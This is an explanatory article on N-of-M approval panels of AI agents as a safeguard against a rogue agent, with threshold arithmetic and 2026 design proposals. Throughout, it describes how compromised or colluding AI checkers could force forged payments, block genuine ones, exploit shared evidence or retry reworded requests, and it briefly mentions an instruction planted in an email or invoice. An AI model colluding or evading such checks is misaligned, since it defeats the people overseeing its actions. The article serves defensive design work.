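# N-of-M Agreement Among AI Agents as a Safeguard Against One Rogue Agent, and Its Limits Under Collusion

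## What N-of-M approval is and what it is meant to prevent

Under N-of-M approval, M parties review a proposed action, and it goes ahead only if at least N of them approve. A 3-of-5 rule, for example, requires three approvals from five reviewers. Banks, armed forces and computer engineers have used versions of the rule for decades. In 2026 several authors proposed applying it to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out tasks on their own and can move money, delete files or reconfigure servers. A single agent can do lasting damage if an attacker takes it over or if it misunderstands its task. The rule is meant to ensure that no action goes ahead on one agent's approval alone.

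### From proposal to action

A company might let an AI agent handle incoming invoices. When the agent proposes to pay one, five checkers review the proposal before any money moves, so M = 5. The decision then works as follows.

1. The proposer, here the invoice agent, submits a complete action: this amount, to this account, for this invoice. It has no vote and does not hold the bank credentials, so it cannot pay by itself.
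2. Each checker examines the proposal and votes to approve or reject it. A checker can be another AI agent, a person, or an ordinary program that compares the account number with the company's register of vendors.
3. The gate, a simple component that does hold the credentials, counts the approvals. A vote that never arrives counts as a rejection.
4. With N or more approvals, the gate makes exactly the payment that the checkers saw. With fewer, it stops the payment.

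The gate counts votes on the invoice without evaluating the invoice itself, and each agent's vote must count equally. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a 2026 catalogue of threats, describes approval screens that instead merge several agents' confidence into one score, where a single agent with a high weight can override the doubts of several agents with lower weights. An attacker who takes over that one agent then controls the outcome, however many other agents took part.

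Raising N makes it harder for any payment to get through, whether good or bad. If N = 1, any one checker can release the payment. If N = M, approval must be unanimous, so any one checker can block it. Majority rule falls between the two, with N = 3 for five checkers.

The pipeline can make two errors. A false approval lets a bad action run, such as paying a forged invoice or paying a genuine one twice. A false rejection stops a good action, such as paying a supplier money the company owes. The two errors seldom do equal harm, because the company can usually pay a late invoice next week but may never recover a transfer to a fraudster.

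An honest checker follows its instructions but can still make mistakes. The probability that it approves a bad action is a, and the probability that it approves a good one is g. In the running example, a = 0.1 and g = 0.9 for every checker, so an honest checker approves about ten of every 100 bad invoices and wrongly rejects about ten of every 100 good ones. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any real system. A checker's vote carries information only if a and g differ, because if they were equal, the checker would approve forged and genuine invoices at the same rate.

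### Four ways in which approvals go wrong

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email that one of the five checkers reads, and from then on this checker approves every invoice from the attacker's company. It is now a compromised, or rogue, agent, which means it votes against its instructions for any reason, whether a takeover, a planted instruction or goals of its own. The other four checkers still read the invoices properly. As long as N is at least 2, the rogue checker can't get an invoice approved unless at least one other checker also approves it.

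This protection depends on the other approvers checking the request themselves. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* also describes approval chains in which one agent analyses the risk, another checks compliance, a third recommends approval and a human reviews the result. A compromised agent early in the chain can insert a malicious recommendation, and the later approvers pass it because they assume it is legitimate, so a request with several approvals may have been examined only once.

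Checkers can also approve an invoice wrongly when there is no attacker. One might misread a digit in the account number, and another might overlook that the company paid the same invoice last month. These honest errors are independent if one checker's mistake on an invoice doesn't make another checker's mistake on it more likely. Independent errors tend to fall on different invoices, so N checkers only occasionally err on the same one.

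In a common-cause failure, the same fault misleads every checker. For example, all five checkers may look up the vendor in the same register, where somebody has changed the account number. Each checker does its job, finds that the numbers match, and approves. The vote is 5 to 0, and the payment goes to a thief. Kurni (2026) notes in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents can inherit the same search result, premise or source, and if it is wrong, a large margin in the vote can reflect a single mistake. The unanimous vote here is poor evidence that the payment is legitimate, because all five checks relied on the same falsified record.

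Collusion is coordination among agents to produce an outcome that the rule was meant to prevent. Three checkers might agree by message to pass each other's favoured payments, or they might send no messages and each expect the others to go along. Unlike the checkers who trusted a falsified register, colluding agents may know that the invoice is bad.

These categories can overlap. If an attacker hides an instruction in the invoice itself, every checker that reads the invoice may follow it, and several agents would then be compromised through one common cause without having coordinated. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. A second, separate vendor register helps if the first has been falsified, but not if the checkers have agreed to ignore both. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to AI agents, similarly treats a malicious minority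 that biases a group decision, correlated failures that produce a false appearance of consensus, and collusive behaviour as separate problems.

A genuine invoice, a falsified register and a successful conspiracy can all produce the same five approvals, so the gate cannot tell them apart from the count. A single compromised agent or an independent honest error usually shows up in the count, because the other checkers are honest and tend to vote the other way. N-of-M approval was built for these two cases, as its older forms show fairly plainly.

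### Where the rule comes from

In banking, the rule is called dual control or joint custody. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, covers it in *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of its manual for bank examiners dated March 2015. The chapter defines dual control as a procedure that makes two or more people equally accountable for the physical protection of items or records. For example, opening a vault might require two keys, or two halves of a combination, each controlled by a different person, which is a 2-of-2 rule.

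According to the same chapter, banks should apply this idea to transactions as well as vaults, dividing the work so that nobody can control a transaction from beginning to end. For example, a loan officer who makes a loan should not also pay out the money. Software can enforce part of this. When a dormant account has a hold on it, a teller can look at the account but needs a second person's approval before making a transaction. The teller and the second person have nearly the same roles as the proposer and the checker in the invoice example.

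The FDIC says of dual control that, if the key holders guard their keys carefully, "only collusion can bypass this control feature". Banks therefore do not rely on dual control alone. The FDIC also recommends that every officer and employee be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year, because an embezzler usually has to be present to manipulate records and answer inquiries. It insists that someone else do the work during the absence.

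The military two-person rule has the same structure. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task and must know the applicable safety and security requirements. A second person who cannot tell a correct procedure from an incorrect one provides no check, for the same reason that a vote with *a* equal to *g* is worthless.

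The military rule is meant to prevent both of the cases named above. In the United States Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), its purpose is to make sure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". An incorrect act can be an honest mistake, while an unauthorized procedure may be malicious. The wording covers only people acting alone. Under the definition in the US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, no lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. In the running example, withholding the bank credentials from the invoice agent serves the same purpose.

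Computer engineers came to the rule from the side of honest error, or rather of broken hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed a scheme they credited to the mathematician John von Neumann. Three identical modules compute the same thing, and a voting circuit passes on the majority output. This is 2-of-3 voting. Let $R_M$ be the probability that one module works. The trio works if no module fails, which has probability $R_M^3$, or if exactly one fails, which has probability $3R_M^2(1-R_M)$. Adding the two gives the reliability of the trio:

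$$R = 3R_M^2 - 2R_M^3$$

Modules that each work 90% of the time give a trio that works 97.2% of the time. At 99% per module, the trio reaches about 99.97%. Voting gains nothing at 50%, and below that it makes the trio less reliable than a single module. If each module works only 40% of the time, the trio works about 35% of the time.

The derivation multiplies the modules' probabilities together, which is valid only if the modules fail independently, as Lyons and Vanderkulk state explicitly. The component that counts the votes can also fail, as it can in any approval gate. Their design therefore uses three voting circuits instead of one, so that a single faulty circuit need not bring down the computer.

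The analogy with approval is limited because a module in that model either works or fails. With only one kind of error, majority voting is the natural choice. A checker reviewing invoices can wrongly approve one or wrongly reject one, with different consequences, and the designer need not set N at a bare majority.

*Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes how the Space Shuttle used this idea in flight. During critical phases such as launch and reentry, four computers received the same input data, ran the same flight-critical program and compared their outputs. A computer whose output differed from the rest was probably broken, and the vote identified it to the crew. The set could identify two failed computers this way, after which the remaining two relied on comparison and self-tests.

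The comparison worked because the four computers ran identical programs on identical inputs, so any difference in output pointed to a hardware fault. But an error in the shared program would have led all four to the same wrong output, and a vote among them would have shown perfect agreement. AI checkers that run on the same model and read the same register have much the same problem, because they share the judgement and evidence that the vote is supposed to test.

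Cryptographic systems apply N-of-M approval to digital keys. Under multi-signature authorization, a transaction is valid only if several key holders take part. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of AI agents that act on public ledgers, describes a closely related method called threshold signing. An AI agent holds one share of a signing key, and independent devices or security services hold the others. Together they produce an ordinary signature without assembling the whole key in one place, so a thief who steals the agent's share cannot sign anything with it alone. Operators sometimes keep the shares in different locations to guard against one event that compromises several of them.

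Agents can combine key shares without reviewing the action they are approving. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) points out that a secret reconstructed from its shares proves only that enough shares were combined. A device can contribute its share to every transaction without checking any of them.

### Proposals for AI agents

The survey by Algithami also describes a fairly complete version of the rule for AI agents. The agents work on a public blockchain, where mistakes are permanent because nobody can ordinarily reverse a finalized transaction. In the survey's Proposer-Verifier-Executor arrangement, strategy agents watch markets and propose transactions. Risk agents assess each proposal independently, for instance by simulating its effects, and vote on it. A program on the blockchain records the votes and enforces the required number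 of approvals. An executor agent then carries out whatever has passed, with no discretion. In terms of the invoice example, the strategy agent is the proposer, the risk agents are the checkers, and the program and the executor together act as the gate.

Algithami presents this as a design pattern, best suited to high-value systems that can tolerate the added complexity and delay. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype in which a panel of AI checkers reviews changes to cloud infrastructure before they are made, and reports tests on 500 scenarios. Schrock's EP-QUORUM proposal, which requires several distinct humans to approve a high-risk agent action before it happens, is an individual draft specification with reference software and no reported deployment.

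In Algithami's assessment, splitting a decision among agents prevents any one of them from acting alone, but makes collusion among them the new dominant failure. The FDIC notes the same limit when two clerks hold the keys to a vault. Experience with bank clerks may be a poor guide to how likely AI agents are to collude, since several agents can be copies of one model.

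## How the count limits one compromised agent

Suppose honest checkers reject every forged invoice and approve every genuine one, so a = 0 and g = 1. Of the M checkers, f are compromised and can vote in any way.

If the rogues want the company to pay a forged invoice, they all approve it. The honest checkers all reject it, so the gate counts f approvals and pays only if f is at least N. If the rogues want to stop a genuine payment, they all reject it. The honest checkers supply M − f approvals, and the payment fails only if that number is smaller than N. Compromised agents therefore have these powers and no others:

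$$\text{force an approval if } f \ge N, \qquad \text{block an approval if } f \ge M - N + 1$$

One rogue agent can't force an approval if N is at least 2, and it can't block one if N is at most M − 1. Both hold exactly when 2 ≤ N ≤ M − 1, which requires at least three checkers, so 2-of-3 is the smallest rule that prevents both. With only two checkers, the designer has to choose between 1-of-2, which prevents only blocking, and 2-of-2, which prevents only forced approval.

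With f rogues instead of one, N must be at least f + 1 and at most M − f. Such an N exists only if M ≥ 2f + 1, so honest checkers must outnumber compromised ones. The table shows how many rogues it takes to force or block an action under each rule.

| N | Rogues needed to force an approval | To block one, M = 3 | To block one, M = 5 | To block one, M = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
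| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | – | – | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | – | – | 1 |

For any N-of-M rule, the number of agents needed to force a payment and the number needed to block one add up to M + 1. Raising N by one means it takes one more rogue agent to force a forged payment and one fewer to block a genuine one. A bare majority protects equally against both, so 3-of-5 withstands two rogues and 4-of-7 withstands three. A company that fears theft more than delay may prefer a higher N, and how much higher depends on what a forged payment and a blocked one would each cost.

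The condition M ≥ 2f + 1 also assumes a trusted gate that receives every vote and counts each once. Agents that must agree on the outcome by exchanging messages with each other generally need M ≥ 3f + 1.

### When honest checkers make mistakes

Real checkers err, and a rogue benefits from their errors. Each rogue that approves a bad action leaves the honest checkers one approval fewer to supply, so f rogues turn an N-of-M rule into an (N − f)-of-(M − f) rule among the honest. If honest checkers err independently, the probability of a false approval is

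$$P(\text{false approval}) = \sum_{k=N-f}^{M-f} \binom{M-f}{k} a^k (1-a)^{M-f-k}$$

Under the 3-of-5 rule with one rogue and a = 0.1, the rogue approves the forged invoice, so the payment goes through if at least two of the four honest checkers also approve it. The probability that none of them approves it is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and the probability that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.2916. The payment therefore goes through with probability 1 − 0.6561 − 0.2916 = 0.0523.

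When an action is good, the rogue rejects it, so all N approvals must come from the M − f honest checkers, each of which approves with probability g = 0.9. The next table shows both calculations for several rules.

| Rule | Bad action approved, no rogue | Bad action approved, one rogue | Good action approved, no rogue | Good action approved, one rogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.1000 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |
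| 2-of-3 | 0.0280 | 0.1900 | 0.972 | 0.810 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.0523 | 0.991 | 0.948 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.919 | 0.656 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0027 | 0.0159 | 0.997 | 0.984 |

The 2-of-3 rule meets the condition for withstanding one rogue, but with a rogue present it approves more forged invoices than a single honest checker would. The rogue approves the forgery, so a mistake by either of the two honest checkers is enough to pass it. This happens 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a single honest checker working alone. The 3-of-5 rule still does better than the single checker when one member is compromised, but the rogue raises its rate of false approvals about sixfold, from 0.86% to 5.23%.

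Raising the threshold to 4-of-5 cuts the false approval rate with one rogue checker to 0.37%. The rogue can then do far more damage by rejecting genuine payments. If it does, only 66% of them get through, compared with 92% when all five checkers are honest.

Requiring N approvals limits one rogue checker's influence but doesn't remove it, because the rogue's vote changes the outcome only when exactly N − 1 honest checkers approve. Under 3-of-5, this happens for about 5% of both forged and genuine invoices. Under 4-of-5, it happens for fewer than 1% of forged invoices but 29% of genuine ones.

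These figures use an average error rate, but an attacker has no reason to submit average forgeries. Suppose the attacker prepares an invoice so convincing that each honest checker approves it with probability 0.3. With one rogue on the panel, the invoice is then paid under the 3-of-5 rule about 35% of the time. A compromised checker could help prepare such an invoice because it knows the checkers' instructions.

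### Conditions for the count to mean anything

The calculations assume that one compromised agent has only one vote. In a badly built pipeline, it might cast several votes, reuse an old one or choose the other voters, and the formulas would then no longer describe the system.

Each checker has to deliver its own vote in a form nobody else can write or alter. If one agent collects five opinions and tells the gate that four were favourable, that agent alone decides the outcome. Digital signatures prevent this, because each checker signs its vote with a private key and the gate verifies the signature. In the prototype that He and Yu describe, each AI checker also runs in a sandbox with no network access. A trusted control system fetches the data the checker may read and places it in the sandbox as a read-only file. The checkers can sign votes but have no authority to execute anything.

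Each checker also needs exactly one identity. A rogue agent that can register under three names can satisfy a 3-of-5 rule alone. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests this condition with three key holders, Alice, Bob and Carol, and 1,000 events in each scenario. One scenario combined Alice's genuine signature with a forged signature from Bob, and another counted Alice twice. The software never accepted either. This is good evidence that the signature checks work as intended, but it can't show whether one person holds both Alice's key and Bob's. That depends on how carefully somebody verified their identities at registration.

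A vote has to apply to one exact action, or the proposer could collect approvals for a payment to a known supplier and then change the account number. The usual remedy is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full text of the action, which changes if any character does. The checkers sign the hash, and the gate checks that it matches the action it is about to carry out. He and Yu have each checker sign a hash of the proposed change, a hash of the evidence for it, and a counter that increases whenever the infrastructure changes, which ties the vote to the state of the system for which the checker cast it.

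The proposer also must not control the gate or choose the panel. Suppose a company has 20 honest checkers and lets the invoice agent consult them until it has found three approvals. Each checker has a 10% chance of approving a given forged invoice, so at least three of the 20 will approve it about 32% of the time. The company is then running a 3-of-20 rule, although it believes it has a 3-of-5 rule with a false approval rate of 0.86%. The agent never has to report any objections from the other 17 checkers. In He and Yu's design, the control system prevents this by selecting the panel from a registry with a fixed algorithm, but they only assume that the machine running the gate is trustworthy.

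Schrock's EP-QUORUM proposal writes most of these conditions down as checks that software can run. No working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted this individual draft. The approvers are people, each using a key held on their own device, but most of the checks would work equally well for AI checkers that hold keys. In Schrock's September 2026 revision, the gate accepts a set of approvals only if all of the following hold:

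- Every signature is valid and covers the hash of this action.
- Every approver is on the list of people eligible to approve it, in the stated role.
- No person fills two places, and the initiator of the action is not among the approvers.
- No two approvals come from the same key, since somebody might have registered one device under two names.
- There are at least N approvals.
- The approvals fall within a time window, by default 15 minutes from the first one.

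The gate refuses if any check fails or if it encounters something it doesn't recognise. It must also get the required number of approvals and the list of approvers from an authenticated source separate from the approvals. Otherwise, a dishonest proposer could attach one valid signature to a policy stating that one is enough.

Under the draft, one invalid signature invalidates the whole set, so a rogue approver could block an action by sending a broken signature. To prevent this, the draft has the system that collects approvals test each one as it arrives and leave out any that fail. The gate then repeats all the checks rather than relying on the collecting system to have done them honestly.

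Some decisions need approvals in a particular order, such as a programme officer before an inspector. Earlier versions of EP-QUORUM tried to prove the order by having each approver sign a reference to the previous approver's document. Schrock found that somebody could prepare all of these documents in advance and have the approvers sign them in reverse. In the current version, the second approver signs a hash of the first approver's completed signature, which can't exist before the first approver has signed. This construction has no formal proof yet, and one team wrote all three programs that test it.

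A valid signature does not establish that the approver understood the action, or even that the screen displayed it correctly. A malicious intermediary could show approvers different versions of a request and still collect valid signatures from all of them. Schrock also forbids implementers from claiming that a quorum is immune to collusion.

### Repeated attempts

A 5% chance per forged invoice is small only if the attacker gets few chances. Suppose a proposer submits the same forged invoice ten times to the 3-of-5 panel with one rogue, and the honest checkers judge it afresh each time. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is

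$$1 - (1 - 0.0523)^{10} \approx 0.42$$

Under 4-of-5, the same ten attempts succeed about 4% of the time, but in practice the attempts are rarely independent. A program that compares account numbers will return the same answer every time, so resubmitting an unchanged invoice doesn't help. AI checkers are less consistent. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) point out in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* that the same AI reviewer may reach different verdicts on the same task in separate runs. A proposer can also reword the justification between attempts, which gives the checkers new text to misjudge.

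Signatures deal with one form of repetition, the reuse of old approvals to obtain a second payment. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the base specification for EP-QUORUM, specifies that each signed approval covers a single-use number and a validity period. A signed refusal is final, so nobody can later turn it into an approval.

A gate that remembers only the hashes of rejected actions does not stop a proposer from making a slightly different request. An invoice for one cent more has a different hash, so the gate will treat it as new. A useful limit has to count attempts against something harder to change, such as the receiving account or the vendor. After two or three refusals, the gate could send the matter to a person.

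### A simulation of compromised validators

Prifti and colleagues also simulated what happens as more members of a panel become compromised. Their paper proposes a language for specifying how people and AI agents divide up software development. Its validators act as checkers, and each returns a pass, a warning or a blocker rather than a yes or no vote. With five validators, the any-one rule requires one pass, the majority rule requires three and the unanimity rule requires all five. The program that implements the language, snodo, also has a quorum rule with a default of two thirds, which means four of five.

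Under all of these rules, a single blocker halts the task, however many validators have passed it. The any-one rule here is therefore much stricter than an ordinary 1-of-5 rule, under which one rogue agent could approve anything.

The simulation used five validators, of which zero to five were compromised, and ran 20,000 trials for each setting. Honest validators had an accuracy of 0.7, and their verdicts were drawn at random, so the study tested the voting rules and not any language model. Compromised validators ignored the task. They always gave a pass in one set of runs and always issued a blocker in the other.

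When compromised validators always voted to pass tasks, the unanimity rule was the most robust, letting through fewer than 1% of bad tasks until three of the five validators were compromised. The any-one rule was the least robust and began letting bad tasks through with only one compromised validator. The majority rule fell between the two.

A simple model shows where this pattern comes from. It assumes that honest validators err independently. When a task is bad, each one issues a blocker with probability 0.7, a warning with probability 0.15, and a pass with probability 0.15. The equal split between warnings and passes is a guess, chosen for simplicity. The three rules then work as follows.

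- Under unanimity, every honest validator has to pass the bad task, which has probability $0.15^{5-f}$. With two rogues this is 0.3%, and with three it is 2.3%.
- Under the any-one rule, a rogue supplies the one pass that is needed. The task gets through if no honest validator issues a blocker, which has probability $0.3^{5-f}$. With one rogue this is 0.8%, and with two it is 2.7%.
- Under majority with two rogues, none of the three honest validators may issue a blocker, and at least one must pass the task. The probability is $0.3^3 - 0.15^3$, or 2.4%. With three rogues, the rogues already form a majority, and the rate is 9%, the same as under the any-one rule.

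This fits the published description, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. An earlier version of the paper gave 18.0% for majority with two rogues and 30.4% for unanimity with three. The 30.4% is hard to reconcile with that version's near-zero rate for unanimity with two rogues. If two independent validators both pass a bad task 30.4% of the time, each passes it about 55% of the time, and three would all pass it about 17% of the time. The order in which the rules fail is more reliable because it follows from the rules themselves.

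In the first runs of the simulation, all four rules gave identical results because of a programming error. Prifti and colleagues found that their software was counting warnings as approvals. Until they corrected it, a user who chose unanimity would have had no more protection than under the any-one rule.

When the rogues always issued blockers, a single rogue stopped every good task under every rule, because the exception for blockers gives each validator a veto whatever the value of N. Some of the specialised checkers in He and Yu's prototype also have a veto, so a rogue in one of those positions would have the same power.

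Prifti and colleagues defend the veto because people can see when a task is wrongly blocked but not when one is wrongly approved. The system records which validator blocked the task and why, and a person can then decide. An operator can also let a suspect validator take part without the power to block. This defense is persuasive for a rogue that blocks everything, because somebody would notice within hours. A rogue that rejected only one supplier's invoices, with a plausible reason each time, would be much harder to tell from a strict but honest checker.

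## How the threshold is chosen

A panel of five checkers that has to withstand one rogue can use N = 2, 3 or 4. To choose among such values, designers can assign a loss to each kind of error and take the N with the lowest average loss. Alternatively, they can estimate how many wrong or missing votes the panel could plausibly produce at once and take an N that still works with that many.

### Minimising the average loss

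The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the average-loss method for a firm whose committee screens investment projects under an N-of-M rule. For the invoice panel, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(N) = P(\text{good action rejected}) + \kappa \, P(\text{bad action approved})$$

The cost ratio κ sets how heavily false approvals count:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(\text{bad}) \times \text{cost of a false approval}}{P(\text{good}) \times \text{cost of a false rejection}}$$

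Suppose one invoice in 100 is forged, paying a forged one costs the company $20,000, and stopping a genuine one costs $50 in staff time. Then κ = (0.01 × 20,000) / (0.99 × 50), or about 4. A false approval costs 400 times as much as a false rejection, but genuine invoices outnumber forged ones 99 to 1, which cancels most of the difference. If 5% of invoices were forged, κ would rise to about 21.

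Comparing neighbouring rules identifies the best N. Raising N from 3 to 4 changes the outcome only for invoices with exactly three approvals. With independent checkers, 7.29% of genuine invoices and 0.81% of forged ones get exactly three. The stricter rule stops both groups, which is worthwhile if 0.0081κ is more than 0.0729, or κ is more than 9.

The same number comes from treating the votes as evidence. A checker is nine times as likely to approve a genuine invoice as a forged one (0.9 against 0.1), and nine times as likely to reject a forged one as a genuine one. With three approvals and two rejections, the rejections cancel two of the approvals. One approval is left, and the vote favours the invoice by 9 to 1. Four approvals and one rejection leave three approvals, which favour it by 9³ = 729 to 1. In general, k approvals from M independent checkers multiply the odds that an action is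 good by

$$\Lambda(k) = \left(\frac{g}{a}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-g}{1-a}\right)^{M-k}$$

The best N is the smallest k for which Λ(k) is at least κ. Sah and Stiglitz derive this condition for independent members. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves it for any panel on which an extra approval never weakens the case for the action, and also measures how correlated errors move the threshold.

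The next table applies the condition to the running example. In the last column, one checker always votes against the truth, and Λ(k) accounts for this. Exactly three approvals then require three of the four honest checkers to approve a genuine invoice (probability 0.2916), but only two of the four to approve a forged one (0.0486), a ratio of 6.

| Rule | Lowest loss when all five are honest | Lowest loss when one votes against the truth |
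|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | κ below 1/729 | κ below about 1/182 |
| 2-of-5 | 1/729 to 1/9 | 1/182 to 1/6 |
| 3-of-5 | 1/9 to 9 | 1/6 to 6 |
| 4-of-5 | 9 to 729 | 6 to about 182 |
| 5-of-5 | above 729 | above about 182 |

When κ is 4, the company should use 3-of-5. When κ is 21, it should use 4-of-5, which has about half the average loss of 3-of-5.

The bottom right entry is misleading if read as advice. With a hostile checker on the panel, unanimity stops every genuine payment but not quite every forged one, so refusing all payments without consulting the panel would be slightly better. Refusing everything already beats 4-of-5 once κ passes about 177. Above that value, no choice of N does better than refusing everything, so the company needs a different panel.

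Sah and Stiglitz also show how the best N changes with conditions. A bare majority is best when κ = 1 and the two error rates are equal. N should rise if bad projects become more common or more harmful. It should also rise as the committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. With equal error rates, it should rise by one for every two new members. When the error rates are equal, more accurate members also bring the best rule back towards a majority. For example, if each checker erred 5% of the time instead of 10%, 3-of-5 would remain the best rule up to κ = 19.

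### How exact the inputs have to be

Nobody knows κ precisely. Li and Hai suggest estimating the share of bad actions from adjudicated past cases and expressing both costs in a common unit. If κ is still uncertain, the designer can calculate which rule has the lowest loss across the plausible range. A rough estimate is often enough, because each of the middle ranges in the table above spans a factor of at least 30. For example, with an honest panel, 4-of-5 has the lowest loss for any κ between 10 and 700.

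The checkers' error rates matter more. Each honest checker approves the convincing forgeries from the previous section with probability 0.3, so an approval is now only three times as likely for a genuine invoice as for a forged one, while a rejection is seven times as likely for a forged one. Three approvals and two rejections therefore multiply the odds that the invoice is genuine by 27/49, or about 0.55, which makes a 3-to-2 vote for approval mild evidence that the invoice is forged. Against forgeries of this quality, 4-of-5 is the best rule for any κ from 0.55 to about 11.6, which includes the company's original estimate of 4.

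The method also assumes that a and g stay the same when N changes. Sah and Stiglitz defend this by showing that, if members approve good projects more than half the time and bad ones less than half the time, each member does better by voting with its own judgment than against it. They exclude members who approve everything, arguing that a firm would do better to shrink the committee.

That exception matters when N is stricter than κ justifies. Under 5-of-5, a checker's vote affects the outcome only if the other four have approved, and four approvals against its own rejection still favour the invoice by 729 to 1. With κ at 21, a checker that understood this and wanted to minimise the company's loss would approve the invoice regardless of what it found. If all five reasoned this way, they would approve every invoice. Under 4-of-5, the best rule for that κ, a checker with the deciding vote does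 best by following its own reading of the invoice. Language models may not reason this way about their own votes, but a designer has little reason to tell them what N is.

### Budgeting for the worst case

Averaging over the possibilities gives an unlikely rogue little weight. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that one of its five checkers always votes against the truth, the switch points move only from 9 to 8.8 and from 729 to about 688. To protect against that rogue regardless of its probability, a designer needs another method.

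*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, July 2026) proposes a way to choose the threshold when checkers can obey every rule of the voting procedure and still reach the wrong answer. He and Yu call such a mistake an epistemic fault, and by "honest" they mean only that a checker follows the procedure. In the paper's opening example, an operator asks to extend a service account from read-only to write access over a production system. Every checker proves its identity, receives the same request and evidence, answers in time and signs a single vote. They approve the change, although it breaks the isolation that the system is supposed to maintain.

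They count three groups of votes:

- f is, as before, the number of compromised checkers the panel has to withstand.
- e is a budget for wrong approvals from the honest checkers. It is the smallest number that these approvals exceed with probability no greater than a chosen risk, such as 5%.
- u is a budget for missing support. It covers honest checkers that fail to approve a good action because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or return something the gate can't use.

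The limits on N follow by counting. A bad action can collect f approvals from the rogues and e from mistaken honest checkers, so N has to be larger than f + e. A good action can count on the M − f honest checkers minus the u that fail to support it, so N can be at most M − f − u:

$$f + e < N \le M - f - u$$

He and Yu prove each half, assuming the actual errors stay within the budgets. A suitable N exists only if M is at least 2f + e + u + 1. When honest checkers never err or go silent, this reduces to the familiar M ≥ 2f + 1.

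Their paper gives a further condition, N > (M + f)/2, for systems without a single trusted gate to record the outcome. Suppose two gates handle payments under a 3-of-5 rule, and somebody submits the same invoice twice with different account numbers. A rogue could approve both versions while the four honest checkers split evenly between them. Each gate would then have three valid approvals, and the company would pay twice. Under the extra condition, any two groups large enough to approve a payment share at least one honest checker, which signs only one version. The company doesn't need this condition if it has one trusted gate that records which invoices it has paid.

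The table below shows worked examples for four panels with f = 1. He and Yu made up the budgets in the first two rows to illustrate the method, and they report no measurements. The last two rows use the running example with a 5% risk for each budget.

| Panel | e | u | N must be at least | N must be at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | No N works |
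| Seven checkers from three model families | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4-of-7 or 5-of-7 |
| Running example, M = 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | No N works |
| Running example, M = 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4-of-7 |

With the extra condition for several gates, the second panel has to use 5-of-7, which is the answer He and Yu give.

The five-checker panel narrowly misses the target. Its four honest checkers produce more than one wrong approval for 5.23% of forged invoices, just over the permitted 5%, so e, which must be a whole number, has to be 2 instead of 1. If the company accepted a 6% risk, both budgets would fall to 1 and 3-of-5 would qualify. On small panels, a tiny change in the target can determine whether any threshold qualifies.

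To set e, He and Yu would run the panel on labelled test cases, count the wrong approvals for each bad action, and take a cautious upper estimate. They warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one failure in a million. Even if no test case exceeded the budget, it would take about three million independent cases to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million do. They also want the estimate to expire, typically after 30 days, and to lapse immediately if a model, tool or data source changes.

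### Why the votes alone can't guarantee a correct decision

He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on who voted and how can guarantee correct approvals. Any usable rule must accept at least one set of votes, such as valid approvals from four named checkers. Without further assumptions, all four could be wrong together and cast the same votes for a forged invoice as for a genuine one. The gate would then pay both invoices.

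Counting votes more cleverly, weighting them or adding signatures doesn't avoid this. A guarantee needs another basis, such as those He and Yu name: a program that can decide correctness with certainty, a trusted verifier, independent evidence for the action, or a justified limit on how many honest checkers will approve a bad action together. Their budget e is one such limit. The running example uses another, calculated from how often three or four checkers will err on the same invoice if each errs independently at a rate of 0.1.

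The proof shows only that votes can't provide certainty in every possible case. They can still be strong evidence, as 729 to 1 is. The proof is useful in practice because it requires designers to explain where their confidence in an approval comes from. "Four checkers agreed" is an incomplete explanation until somebody has tested how often four checkers agree on something false.

### Which method to use

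The two methods can disagree. With seven checkers, one of them hostile, and κ = 50, the average loss is lowest under 5-of-7, because false approvals are expensive. The budget method with both risks set at 5% allows only 4-of-7, because under 5-of-7 the rogue and ordinary errors together would stop 11% of genuine payments. The method rules out 5-of-7 even if the company would accept a few more late payments in exchange for fewer thefts. Because the budget method has no κ, the company can express a preference between the two errors only through the risk levels it chooses.

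Minimising average loss suits frequent decisions whose individual costs the company can absorb, such as ordinary invoices. Budgets are better where a single failure could be ruinous or where the designer wants the panel to withstand a stated number of rogues. Budgets also have the advantage that sometimes no N meets them, whereas minimising the loss always produces a best N, even for a panel unfit for the job.

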